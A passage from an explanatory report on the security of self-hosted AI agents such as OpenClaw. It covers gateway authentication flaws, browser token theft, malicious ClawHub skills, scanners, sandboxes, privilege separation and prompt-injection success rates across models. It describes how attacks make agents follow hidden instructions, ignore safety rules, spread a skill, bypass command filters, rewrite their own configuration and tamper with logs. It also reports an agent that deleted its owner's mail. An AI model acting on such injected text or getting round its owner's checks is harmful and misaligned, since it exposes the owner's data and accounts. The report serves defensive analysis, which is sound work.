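Some owners who took more care were also exposed. They kept the gateway local and put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them on. When the proxy ran on the same machine, every connection it passed on seemed to come from that machine. The gateway trusted local connections automatically, so it treated strangers as the owner.

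The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly reported this error, and the project later made him its lead security adviser. Clawdbot's *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy (#1795)* corrected it. The gateway now checks requests for the labels that proxies add. If it finds them and the owner has not listed the proxy as trusted, it no longer treats the connection as local, and it rejects the connection if authentication is off.

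According to Bitdefender, an intruder can impersonate the owner, add messages to conversations and copy data from connected accounts. Some exposed instances let anyone run commands on the host machine without logging in, but Bitdefender says many others were properly secured.

It's unclear how often intruders have used this access. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, which SiliconANGLE took as a sign that some were already compromised. But hosting companies reassign IP addresses between customers, so some of those breaches may have happened before OpenClaw was installed.

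### Takeover through the owner's browser

Even a gateway that was closed to the internet could be attacked through the owner's web browser. The security company depthfirst described one such flaw, CVE-2026-25253, on 1 February 2026 in depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.)

OpenClaw's browser control panel logs in to the gateway with a secret token. The panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, then connected to that address and sent the token without the owner's confirmation. An attacker could put their own address in a link and receive the token when the owner clicked it.

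An attacker with the stolen token normally couldn't reach a local gateway directly, but the owner's browser could, and the gateway didn't check which website a connection came from. A hostile page could connect through the browser, log in with the token, turn off approval prompts, move commands out of the sandbox and run commands of its own. Approval prompts and the sandbox restrain the agent, but someone with the owner's token can change them as easily as the owner can. The attacker's commands didn't have to pass through the model, so even in an API setup the model's developer might see none of them.

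GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed it on 29 January, in version 2026.1.29, by making the panel ask for confirmation before connecting to a new gateway. The same release fixed two other serious flaws, one of which let commands escape the sandbox. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation of CVE-2026-25253.

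On 26 February, Oasis Security published a flaw that attackers could exploit without a stolen token. If the owner visited a hostile page, a script on it could connect to the local gateway and guess the password hundreds of times a second. The gateway limited wrong guesses from other machines but not from the one it ran on. Once the script had the password, the gateway approved it as a new device without asking the owner. In Oasis Security's demonstration, the script took full control of the agent with no visible sign. The attack relied on a human-chosen password, since a long random token would be impractical to guess. OpenClaw fixed the flaw within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25.

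Like the proxy error, both browser attacks exploited the assumption that a local connection comes from the owner. This assumption fails in a browser, which runs code from other people's websites on the owner's machine. The January fix stopped the control panel from leaking its token, but web pages could evidently still connect to a local gateway, because Oasis used such a connection a month later.

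### Whether owners update

Many owners didn't install the fix immediately. In early February, less than two weeks after the 29 January release, most of the exposed instances that SecurityScorecard found were still running older versions, according to Techzine. SecurityScorecard classified 63% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable. These figures don't show how many owners updated later. The OpenClaw foundation could publish better evidence, because the daily update check includes each installation's version.

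*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) provides longer-term evidence on Ollama, a program that people use to run open-weight models on their own hardware. The study tracked exposed Ollama servers across five security fixes, up to 13 February 2026. Depending on the fix, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with an outdated version upgraded in place. Another 30% to 65% were no longer visible, while between 882 and 1,796 new addresses appeared with already outdated versions.

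Some of the owners who disappeared may have updated and closed their server to the internet, which would be the best possible response. Exposed servers also probably belong to less attentive owners than average. OpenClaw's daily check may help its owners do better, but they have had far more updates to keep up with, and nobody installs updates for the forgotten agents on rented servers.

### Why a skill is both text and code

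An owner who keeps the gateway closed and up to date can still install a harmful skill. Any scripts in the skill's folder are ordinary programs, so conventional security software can examine them. The skill's instructions are written in plain language in a file called SKILL.md, but the model can turn them into commands.

A parcel-tracking skill might include an instruction to first install a helper program from a website. The skill's folder contains no malicious code, and many legitimate skills include similar instructions. The harmful program is on the website, where the attacker can replace it after the skill has passed inspection.

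Criminals used this method on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. Koi Security began checking ClawHub in late January and found 341 malicious skills, part of a campaign now known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February, investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. To publish a skill, the attackers needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. They imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their download counts. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and keys for AI models.

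*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Most of the skills delivered conventional malware, and a few large campaigns accounted for much of the total. A small number attacked the agent itself, including one that rewrote its prompt to make spreading the skill part of the agent's purpose.

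*SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports that 91% of the malicious skills contained prompt injection. This is compatible with the finding that most were conventional malware, because a false instruction to install something can count as both.

These attacks are better documented than prompt injection by email because real criminals carried them out. Zheng and colleagues cite a security firm that found evidence of malicious code running on affected computers. The number of victims is unknown, and download counts are a poor guide because the attackers inflated them.

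### Does a quarter of skills have a flaw?

Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work at Cisco, tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. The skill silently sent data to its author's server and contained instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. Someone had manipulated the registry's rankings to list it as the most popular skill. Chang and his colleagues also wrote that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability.

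The 26% figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) by Liu, Wang and colleagues, though people sometimes cite it as Cisco's finding about OpenClaw. They used an automated scanner to check 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two directories other than ClawHub. The 26% includes skills with malicious code, careless code or patterns that could enable harm, such as requests for more file access than a skill needs. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that strongly suggested malice. Among skills designed for security testing, many of which are supposed to contain attack techniques, the scanner flagged 67.4%.

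Other studies give very different shares. The security company Snyk found flaws in 36.8% of ClawHub skills, according to *SoK*. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports a narrower count of skills that exposed credentials. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, cites both Cisco's estimate of the campaign's share of ClawHub and a study that confirmed skills were malicious by examining their behavior.

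| Reported by | Skills examined | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK*, from Snyk | ClawHub | At least one security flaw | 36.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two other directories | Any weakness or risky pattern | 26.1% |
| *SKILLLITE*, from Cisco | ClawHub during the campaign | Malicious skills | about 20% |
| TechInformed, from Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub | Flaws that exposed credentials | 7.1% |
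| Liu and colleagues | The same 31,132 | Patterns that suggest malice | 5.2% |
| *SKILLLITE*, from an earlier study | 98,380 from public registries | Malice confirmed by behaviour | 0.16% |

The 26% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of skills that deserve a closer look, but not of the share that would steal from their users. The risk on ClawHub also changed quickly, because a few accounts could add hundreds of malicious skills in days.

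### What the scanners catch

In February, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines with other checks. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub approved skills that VirusTotal rated benign, blocked those it rated malicious, and kept suspicious ones available with a warning. It also rescanned every active skill daily. The maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet", according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

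By June, ClawHub was combining VirusTotal with two other tools, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). One searches for dangerous patterns in the code and text, and the other, SkillSpector, adds a language model's judgement. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that several malicious skills still got through that month, including two that stole data from Macs.

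Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub listings and found that the scanners disagreed on 38%. Measured against a reference standard, the language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, while the pattern-matching scanner caught 22%. Only about half of VirusTotal's flags were correct. An estimated 24% of the listings that no scanner flagged deserved a flag.

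A flag in this study may mean only that a skill looks suspicious, so not all the missed skills were malware. The language-model scanner rated 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious. If ClawHub's February rules still apply, scanning mainly produces a large number of warnings, which owners can ignore.

Stricter blocking would also hurt honest authors. In a post from about the end of April, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw says its team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

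### Young software or a risky design?

O'Reilly thinks the faults he found are ordinary. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he says that misplaced trust in proxies, poisoned add-ons and similar problems "have been plaguing traditional software for decades".

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 published security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May. But Steinberger argues in OpenClaw's post that the attention has also produced many worthless reports. By 30 April, the project had received 1,309 reports and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Some were only about an agent's ability to run commands, which is what it's for. The maintainers were judging reports about their own work, so they may have dismissed some too quickly, but even they found 14 critical reports worth publishing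 in under four months.

An audit of OpenClaw by the security company Trail of Bits, completed by September 2026, was more favourable. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities: 2 high-severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. AI tools searched for flaws and human experts reviewed the results. Some permissions were lost or changed as a request passed through several steps, and some long-running tasks kept using access that the owner had revoked. OpenClaw fixed all the actionable problems in version 2026.8.1 and long-term support version 2026.7.33.

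The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, which is also a major donor to OpenClaw's foundation. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the programme pairs Trail of Bits engineers with a project's maintainers, which is a good way to get bugs fixed. The absence of critical findings is encouraging after the flaws of January and February, but it doesn't show that no critical flaws remain.

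In a York University study, Akhond and colleagues put more of the blame on the design. Besides the 162 Reddit posts, they kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues labelled as security problems. They sorted the 521 weaknesses into 59 types from a standard catalogue. Access control made up 35.3% of the total, exposure of sensitive data 18.4%, injection 16.7% and unsafe execution 11.7%. They consider access control, injection and unsafe execution more "structural" than problems such as poor logging or badly stored keys, because a model chooses the actions and untrusted text can influence its choice.

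By that classification, about 64% of the weaknesses are structural. This probably overstates the role of the design, because the access category includes gateways left open without a password, which is an ordinary mistake. The sample also can't show how common any weakness is among owners, because it consists of public complaints and a single post could count several times. The 162 posts produced 329 of the 521 weaknesses.

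In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified 470 advisories and found 121 in the gateway and 119 in the connections to chat platforms. They argue that each part of OpenClaw had its own rules for whom to trust, so a fix in one part often left the same mistake in others. Several of the 15 chat connections, for example, identified senders by details that users can change. Another self-hosted agent could avoid this architectural fault by checking permissions in one place.

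Another 77 advisories concerned the filter that decides which commands the agent may run. It identified approved commands by their text, but the same command can be written in many ways. Most programs avoid this problem because their programmers choose the commands in advance. A general-purpose agent is useful because its model can write new commands, so the problem is much harder to remove.

Steinberger responds that OpenClaw is designed for "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access. He objects to *Agents of Chaos* on those grounds, because it let strangers give orders to agents that had broad access and no sandbox. His defence is fair for someone who uses an agent alone, but it fits less well with OpenClaw 2.0, whose shared sessions are meant for several people. It also doesn't cover malicious skills, which the trusted person installs.

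Most of the flaws look like ordinary faults of young software and should become rarer as the code matures, but the damage each one can do comes from OpenClaw's design. A proxy error that would expose photos in a photo album exposed a command line and the owner's accounts in OpenClaw. The defaults still add to the damage. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, version 2.0 added a credential store but doesn't encrypt the credentials on disk. With the sandbox also off, an intruder or malicious skill that can run commands may be able to read them all.

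## Limits an owner can set, and what they leave open

An owner can limit the damage from such flaws by turning on the sandbox, giving the agent fewer credentials and restricting who can reach it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* recommends first deciding who can talk to the agent, then deciding where it can act, and assuming that someone will manipulate the model anyway. This order makes sense because limits on senders and tools don't depend on the model's judgement.

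### What OpenClaw and Hermes Agent do by default

OpenClaw 2.0 restricts who can reach the agent but puts few limits on what the agent can do. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway normally accepts only local connections, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and a list controls group access. In ready-made container images, however, the gateway accepts connections from other machines, so someone who chooses a container for safety also has to set up authentication.

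The agent has few restrictions once it accepts a message. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the sandbox is off and commands run on the gateway's machine without approval. For owners who don't want their credentials in the unencrypted secret store, OpenClaw suggests an outside service such as 1Password. Encrypting the store would help if someone stole a disk or a backup, but it would help less against an intruder who can run commands as the owner, who could probably read a key stored on the same machine.

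Version 2.0 also introduced roles for people who share an installation. OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe them as limits on collaboration among people who trust each other, not as isolation between hostile users. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways.

These defaults had probably not changed by November. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the 10 November notes for version 2026.11.3, which list no new configuration options. The release did close some smaller gaps. For example, certain background programs no longer inherit gateway secrets they don't need.

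Hermes Agent also seems to leave isolation to its owner. According to OpenClaw, Hermes can run commands, file operations and Python code on a separate backend if the owner configures one, and what that code can reach depends on the owner's settings. This is a competitor's description of one feature, so it isn't enough to determine which program is safer when first installed.

### Separate accounts and machines

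OpenClaw recommends that a company team run its shared agent on a dedicated machine, with a separate user account and browser profile and no personal Apple, Google or password-manager logins. The same advice suits an agent used by one person. An intruder on a separate machine finds only what the owner has put there, so files on the owner's laptop, such as tax records, are much harder to reach.

Running an agent on a separate machine doesn't protect accounts that it can log in to from anywhere. Summer Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, but it deleted mail from an online inbox. To protect the inbox, an owner can give the agent its own address and forward selected messages to it. The agent can still draft replies and manage a shared calendar, but it won't see an urgent email that nobody forwarded. For many owners, that would defeat the purpose of an agent that checks their mail every half hour.

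OpenClaw also recommends encrypting the whole disk. This protects files if a thief has the computer and it is switched off, but not while the computer is running, because the operating system then decrypts them for any program with permission to read them.

### Permitted senders

A list of permitted senders stops strangers from giving the agent orders by chat. Keeping the list takes a private owner little effort, since they approve each new contact only once. But someone who wants the agent to answer customers would have to open the list to strangers.

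The list of people allowed to message the agent doesn't cover what the agent reads. Tools pass emails and web pages to the model no matter who wrote them, and a permitted friend may unknowingly forward a hostile document. Everyone on the list also shares the agent's access, so a flatmate added to control the heating may be able to ask the agent for the owner's bank statements.

### The sandbox

With the sandbox on, OpenClaw runs commands and file operations in a container. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes one setting that covers every session and another that covers group chats but not the owner's main conversation. The container normally has no network connection, can't change its own system files and has access to a separate workspace instead of the owner's folders. A malicious script inside it therefore can't read the owner's documents or contact the attacker's server. This protection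 stopped the worm in *AgentWorm*.

The gateway, the chat connections and any tool the owner has exempted stay outside the container, so an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email may still be able to send messages. By default, agents with the messaging tool can also write to other conversations and chat platforms.

The sandbox makes the agent less useful. New software packages fail to install because the network is off. The standard container lacks Node.js, which some skills need, and doesn't receive API keys from the owner's environment. People who installed OpenClaw through npm must build the container image themselves before sandboxed commands will run. To let the agent install packages, the owner has to turn the network on, make the system files writable and give the agent administrator rights inside the container, which undoes much of the protection.

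Owners can also believe the sandbox is on when it isn't. OpenClaw's security audit checks for this mistake, where someone has configured the container in detail but left sandbox mode off.

### Restricted tools and network access

If an owner removes the email tool, the model can't use it, even if a hostile message gets it to try. But a tool restriction is weak if the agent keeps its command line, because an agent without the file-writing tool can still write a file with a shell command.

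A list of approved commands doesn't solve this problem either. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes a 2025 test by IBM researchers of a proprietary assistant that fixed bugs on GitHub. Its developers had allowed only certain commands, excluded the one that deletes files and banned a risky option of the file-search program "find". The testers used a similar option that the developers had overlooked. They also used a little-known feature of "sed", a program for editing text, to run any command. From there they opened a connection to an outside server and found copies of customers' code.

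The agent may also be able to change the rules. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this problem in OpenClaw. The program kept a list of settings the model wasn't allowed to change, but developers maintained it by hand, and it fell behind as they added settings. A manipulated model with access to the gateway tool could therefore change how commands ran or where credentials went.

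OpenClaw's optional proxy for outgoing traffic is a more promising way to protect credentials. The agent's command receives a placeholder instead of the real API key, and the proxy inserts the key only when the request goes to an address the owner has approved for that key. If instructions on a hostile web page lead the agent to send its OpenAI key elsewhere, the proxy blocks the request. A program that bypasses the proxy can send only the placeholder.

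The proxy is off by default and protects only keys in the secret store. According to OpenClaw, an agent can still read an old unencrypted copy of a credential if the owner left it in a file the agent can open. Other data can go anywhere unless the owner adds a list of permitted destinations, and a program can bypass that list by connecting without the proxy. The proxy also doesn't work for commands run in the sandbox, so an owner can't use both protections for the same command.

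### Approval and logs

OpenClaw 2.0 lets owners give each session one of four permission levels, from read-only to full access. Sessions from before the upgrade keep their old permissions until someone changes them. When the agent asks for approval to run a command, the owner's answer applies only to that command. OpenClaw checks that a script hasn't changed since the owner reviewed it. Owners can approve a recurring job once and revoke the approval later.

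OpenClaw's approvals show the owner the command itself, which is much better than the GitHub assistant's system, which treated a user's request to look at a bug report as consent to everything the assistant then did. Testers hid instructions in an empty link in a bug report, so the person approving the job saw an ordinary page while the assistant read the raw text with the instructions in it. But an OpenClaw owner who doesn't understand the command line can't judge the command, and one who gets too many requests may stop reading them.

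Logs let an owner find out what happened, but they don't prevent it. OpenClaw removes recognised secrets from its transcripts, and since version 2.0 it has recorded why it allowed or refused certain actions. Pirch and colleagues tested four agent programs and found that an attacker could tamper with the logs in three, including OpenClaw. A log would be more reliable if programs could add entries but not change old ones, or if a copy were sent to another machine. The copy would contain the owner's private messages, so the owner would have to protect it as well.

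### Privilege separation

Privilege separation splits a program into a part that handles risky input with few rights and a part that has the rights to act but accepts only limited messages from the first. In an agent, one instance of a model can read untrusted text without access to tools, while a second instance of the same model has the tools but never sees that text.

Take the earlier inbox example, in which a delivery notice told the agent to forward the clinic's latest message to an archive address. With privilege separation, the agent could handle the inbox like this:

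1. The harness starts a reader with the emails and no tools.
2. The reader fills in a fixed form for each email: its type, any appointment time, and whether it needs a reply.
3. The harness checks the form with ordinary code. It accepts a valid date in the date field, for example, and rejects a sentence.
4. The harness starts an actor with the calendar and email tools, and gives it the owner's request and the completed form.

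The delivery notice can still deceive the reader, but the reader can't send an email, and it can't pass on the archive address because the form has no field for one. Privilege separation therefore prevents the theft of the clinic's message. The attacker can still supply false facts, such as a wrong appointment time, and the actor may put them in the calendar.

The less the reader can pass to the actor, the stronger the protection. If the reader can write a free-text summary for the actor, the attacker can try to get the instruction copied into the summary, where the actor would read it. When the owner has only asked for a summary, the harness can show it to the owner but not to the actor. The harness can also store an email under a number, so that the actor can file "message 3" without reading it.

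Other tasks are harder to divide this way. If the clinic sends a questionnaire, the actor has to read the questions to answer them from the owner's records, and an attacker could have written those questions. Someone also has to design a form for each kind of task, which reduces the flexibility that makes a general-purpose agent attractive. The second instance adds cost and delay.

Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate separation of this kind in the four programs they studied. All four put the results of their tools into one shared context, so text from one tool could influence how the next was used. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool only the data it needs, and labelling text with its origin so that code outside the model can enforce rules about it.

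An owner could try to build the arrangement from two OpenClaw agents on one gateway, but by default any agent that has tools and runs outside the sandbox can read and search every other agent's sessions. The actor could therefore open the reader's transcript and find the hostile email. Sandboxing only the reader doesn't hide its transcript. The owner would have to restrict access to sessions and set up a narrow way to pass the form across, which would take programming.

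Privilege separation also leaves some of the earlier problems unsolved. It wouldn't have helped Yue, whose agent lost her own instruction, and it doesn't stop a malicious skill that the owner has installed for the actor.

### Wrappers and watchers

Some projects put limits around the whole agent so that owners don't have to set them up one by one. NanoClaw replaces OpenClaw with a much smaller program that runs each agent in a container. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, released in March 2026, runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in a container. It prevents the agent from changing its own configuration and keeps credentials where the agent can't read them directly.

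NemoClaw also filters network traffic. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists the destinations NemoClaw allows by default, which include Anthropic, GitHub, ClawHub and Telegram. The owner decides whether to allow others. The filter blocks a simple upload to an attacker's server, but anyone can use GitHub and Telegram, so an agent with an account there might still send data to an attacker.

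Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on NemoClaw, OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw and the minimal Nanobot. They used each program's recommended settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each program succeeded.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
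| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protection of files, settings and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Reliable logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

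The sandboxes worked well at protecting what they are meant to protect. NemoClaw kept attackers away from credentials and program files, and its only failure among these protections was exposing its system prompt. But every program let an attacker read another user's data and send messages to outsiders. The messages matter more to an owner who uses the agent alone.

OpenClaw's total overstates the danger to that owner. Eleven of the 16 attacks came from someone who could already message the agent, and OpenClaw warns owners not to give access to anyone they don't trust. The other five came from a malicious skill, which the warning doesn't cover. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most of the attacks still worked, though some needed new wording.

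*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects an agent with three layers. A skill adds written safety rules to the agent's prompt, a plugin checks the agent's behaviour while it runs, and a second agent, the "watcher", follows the session and can stop an action or require the owner's confirmation. The paper rates the skill as the weakest protection because the model may ignore the rules and an attacker can tell the agent to delete them. The plugin uses few resources but relies on known patterns. The paper rates the watcher as the safest because the agent can't easily switch it off.

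The designers assigned these ratings themselves, and the watcher has weaknesses too. It is a language-model agent, so a hostile message might also deceive it, though the attacker would have to deceive both agents. It also depends on software inside OpenClaw for information about the session, and an intruder might disable that software. Owners can run the watcher on their own machine or in the cloud. A cloud watcher could restore some of the outside oversight that a fully local setup lacks, but it would send another company the kind of information that self-hosting was supposed to keep private.

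### Who should do the work

OpenClaw's developers treat the owner as a trusted operator who decides how much protection to add. They describe unrestricted command execution as "the chosen default for trusted personal-assistant setups". They also close reports of prompt injection unless the attack bypasses a login, a policy or a sandbox. If the sandbox is off and commands need no approval, an email could get the agent to run a harmful command without bypassing any of these, and the project wouldn't count that as a vulnerability.

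This position is reasonable for a free tool whose users know what they are installing. Steinberger warned most non-technical people not to install it. A strict sandbox would break many of the tasks that attract people to OpenClaw, so owners might turn it off. OpenClaw also has one command that shows whether the sandbox is active and another that checks for risky settings.

Pirch and colleagues argue that "a system should be secure by default", because ordinary owners can't be expected to understand the consequences of each setting. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* adds that stricter settings can cause mistakes of their own. OpenClaw's permission rules can apply to the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool, with a complicated order of precedence. An owner may write a valid rule that permits more than intended, and an audit won't detect this because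 it can't compare the rule with the owner's intent. The researchers judged this from reading the code as it stood in February, and they didn't measure how often owners make such mistakes. They want ready-made sandboxes that owners can use without security expertise.

The critics have the stronger case now that hosting companies install OpenClaw with one click and many owners never see a warning meant for programmers. As a compromise, OpenClaw could sandbox group chats by default but not the owner's main conversation, an arrangement it already offers as a setting. This default would require Docker or a similar program on every machine, and it wouldn't protect a main conversation in which the agent reads email. But hosting companies could set up the sandbox for their customers, who are probably the owners least likely to do it themselves.

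## Open-weight models compared with models behind an API

With OpenClaw's default settings, the model is almost the only safeguard that stops a hostile email from leading to a harmful command. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* that OpenClaw relies mainly on the model for its security. If an owner changes only the model, the agent keeps the same files, tools and credentials, but it may become easier or harder to manipulate and may refuse different requests.

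Refusals protect other people from an agent's owner. Someone who removes a model's refusals to commit fraud still wants an agent that ignores instructions in spam, because resistance to prompt injection protects the owner from strangers.

### The same harness with different models

Several studies each repeated the same attacks on OpenClaw while it ran on different models. Shan and colleagues used 47 harmful scenarios, including encoded commands and a file with hidden instructions. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) tested prompt injection on three older models. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 cases to test whether outside text can get into the agent's memory, rules or skills, and another 150 to test whether the agent acts on such text once it is there. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in these studies and in *LivePI*, the May 2026 test of email and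 chat attacks. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test on OpenClaw | API models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | 17% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 72% (Kimi K2.5), 83% (DeepSeek V3.2) |
| LivePI | 11% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 30% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 17% (Kimi K2.5), 28% (GLM-5) |
| *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* | 37% (GPT-5.2) | 31% (DeepSeek-R1), 35% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
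| Li and colleagues, planting the text | 55% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 65% (GPT-5.4) | 81% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Li and colleagues, acting on it | 45% (GPT-5.4) to 72% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 91% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in both tests that included it, but in three of the five rows an API model did worse than an open-weight one. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro probably exaggerate its weakness, because Li and colleagues used that model to write the attacks and kept the cases in which the attack worked on OpenClaw running the same model.

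Attack success rates also vary a lot among API models. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 40% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 75% of the time with GPT-5.1. *Your Agent, Their Asset* found that written instructions hidden in a skill worked 75% of the time on Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet and 3.3% of the time on its larger Opus. When the skill contained a harmful script instead, the attack worked at least 77% of the time on every model, so a better model helps little if it runs harmful code without recognising the danger.

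The harness can matter more than the model. When Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on SeClaw, a security-focused harness, attacks using planted text succeeded in only 20% of cases, far below the rate for any model on OpenClaw. But the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, 56% instead of 79%. A stricter harness doesn't always make up for a weaker model, since attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro still succeeded in 63% of cases on ZeroClaw, another security-focused harness that protected the API models well.

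*SecureClaw* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for people with less powerful computers. Its system enforces limits outside the model. When the agent ran on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, none of 2,000 attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed 94% of its tasks. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether SecureClaw would stop attacks designed specifically against it.

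### The gap in 2025 and 2026

In the best-known comparison, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

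By the following summer the gap had narrowed for at least one Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents, hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American API models.

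*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models. Some of the injections asked for something unrelated to the user's task. Others asked for a plausible but wrong result, such as an event announcement with the start time moved from 10 to 11. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Type | Unrelated result | Plausible wrong answer | Plausible wrong step by an agent |
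|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | API | 0.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | API | 2.4% | 19.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | API | 0.4% | 33.0% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 0.9% | 35.7% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1.1% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Open-weight | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open-weight | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.2% |

The obvious attacks now fail against nearly all of these models. Subtler ones still work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as badly against them as most of the open-weight models. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek and set it to low for most of the others. The last column comes from AgentDojo, one of their two agent benchmarks. On the other, Kimi K3 did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

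Attacks with plausible results are a concern for owners because they are harder to notice. If an injection makes the agent forward a mailbox, the owner may eventually see the sent message, but a dentist appointment entered for the wrong hour looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Openness, size or training?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how the model responds to an email, so openness can't directly cause the gap. The gap more likely comes from how much work a developer puts into training the model to resist attacks.

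Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reached this conclusion from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models without knowing which model they were attacking. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for another API model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The open-weight Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8% although it scored about as well as Gemini on a hard science test. The open-weight models were weaker on the whole, but so were Amazon's API models. (Several of the paper's contributors work for companies whose models were in the competition.)

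Larger models seem to do better within one developer's range. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the smaller Sonnet, which did better than the even smaller Haiku. Across developers, general ability was only weakly related to resistance, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are both fast, cheap versions of larger models, but in Gong and colleagues' results, DeepSeek's did worst on both kinds of answer and Gemini's did best.

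Open weights affect security indirectly, because a developer that runs its own model can put classifiers around it. CAISI left these safeguards on when it tested the security of American models, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, as an owner would run it. The comparison fairly reflects what owners get, but overstates the difference between the models themselves.

Attackers can also practise on downloaded weights without any company noticing, but the attacks they develop often fail on other models. When Dziemian and colleagues reused attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on weaker models. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

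### Refusals, and how people remove them

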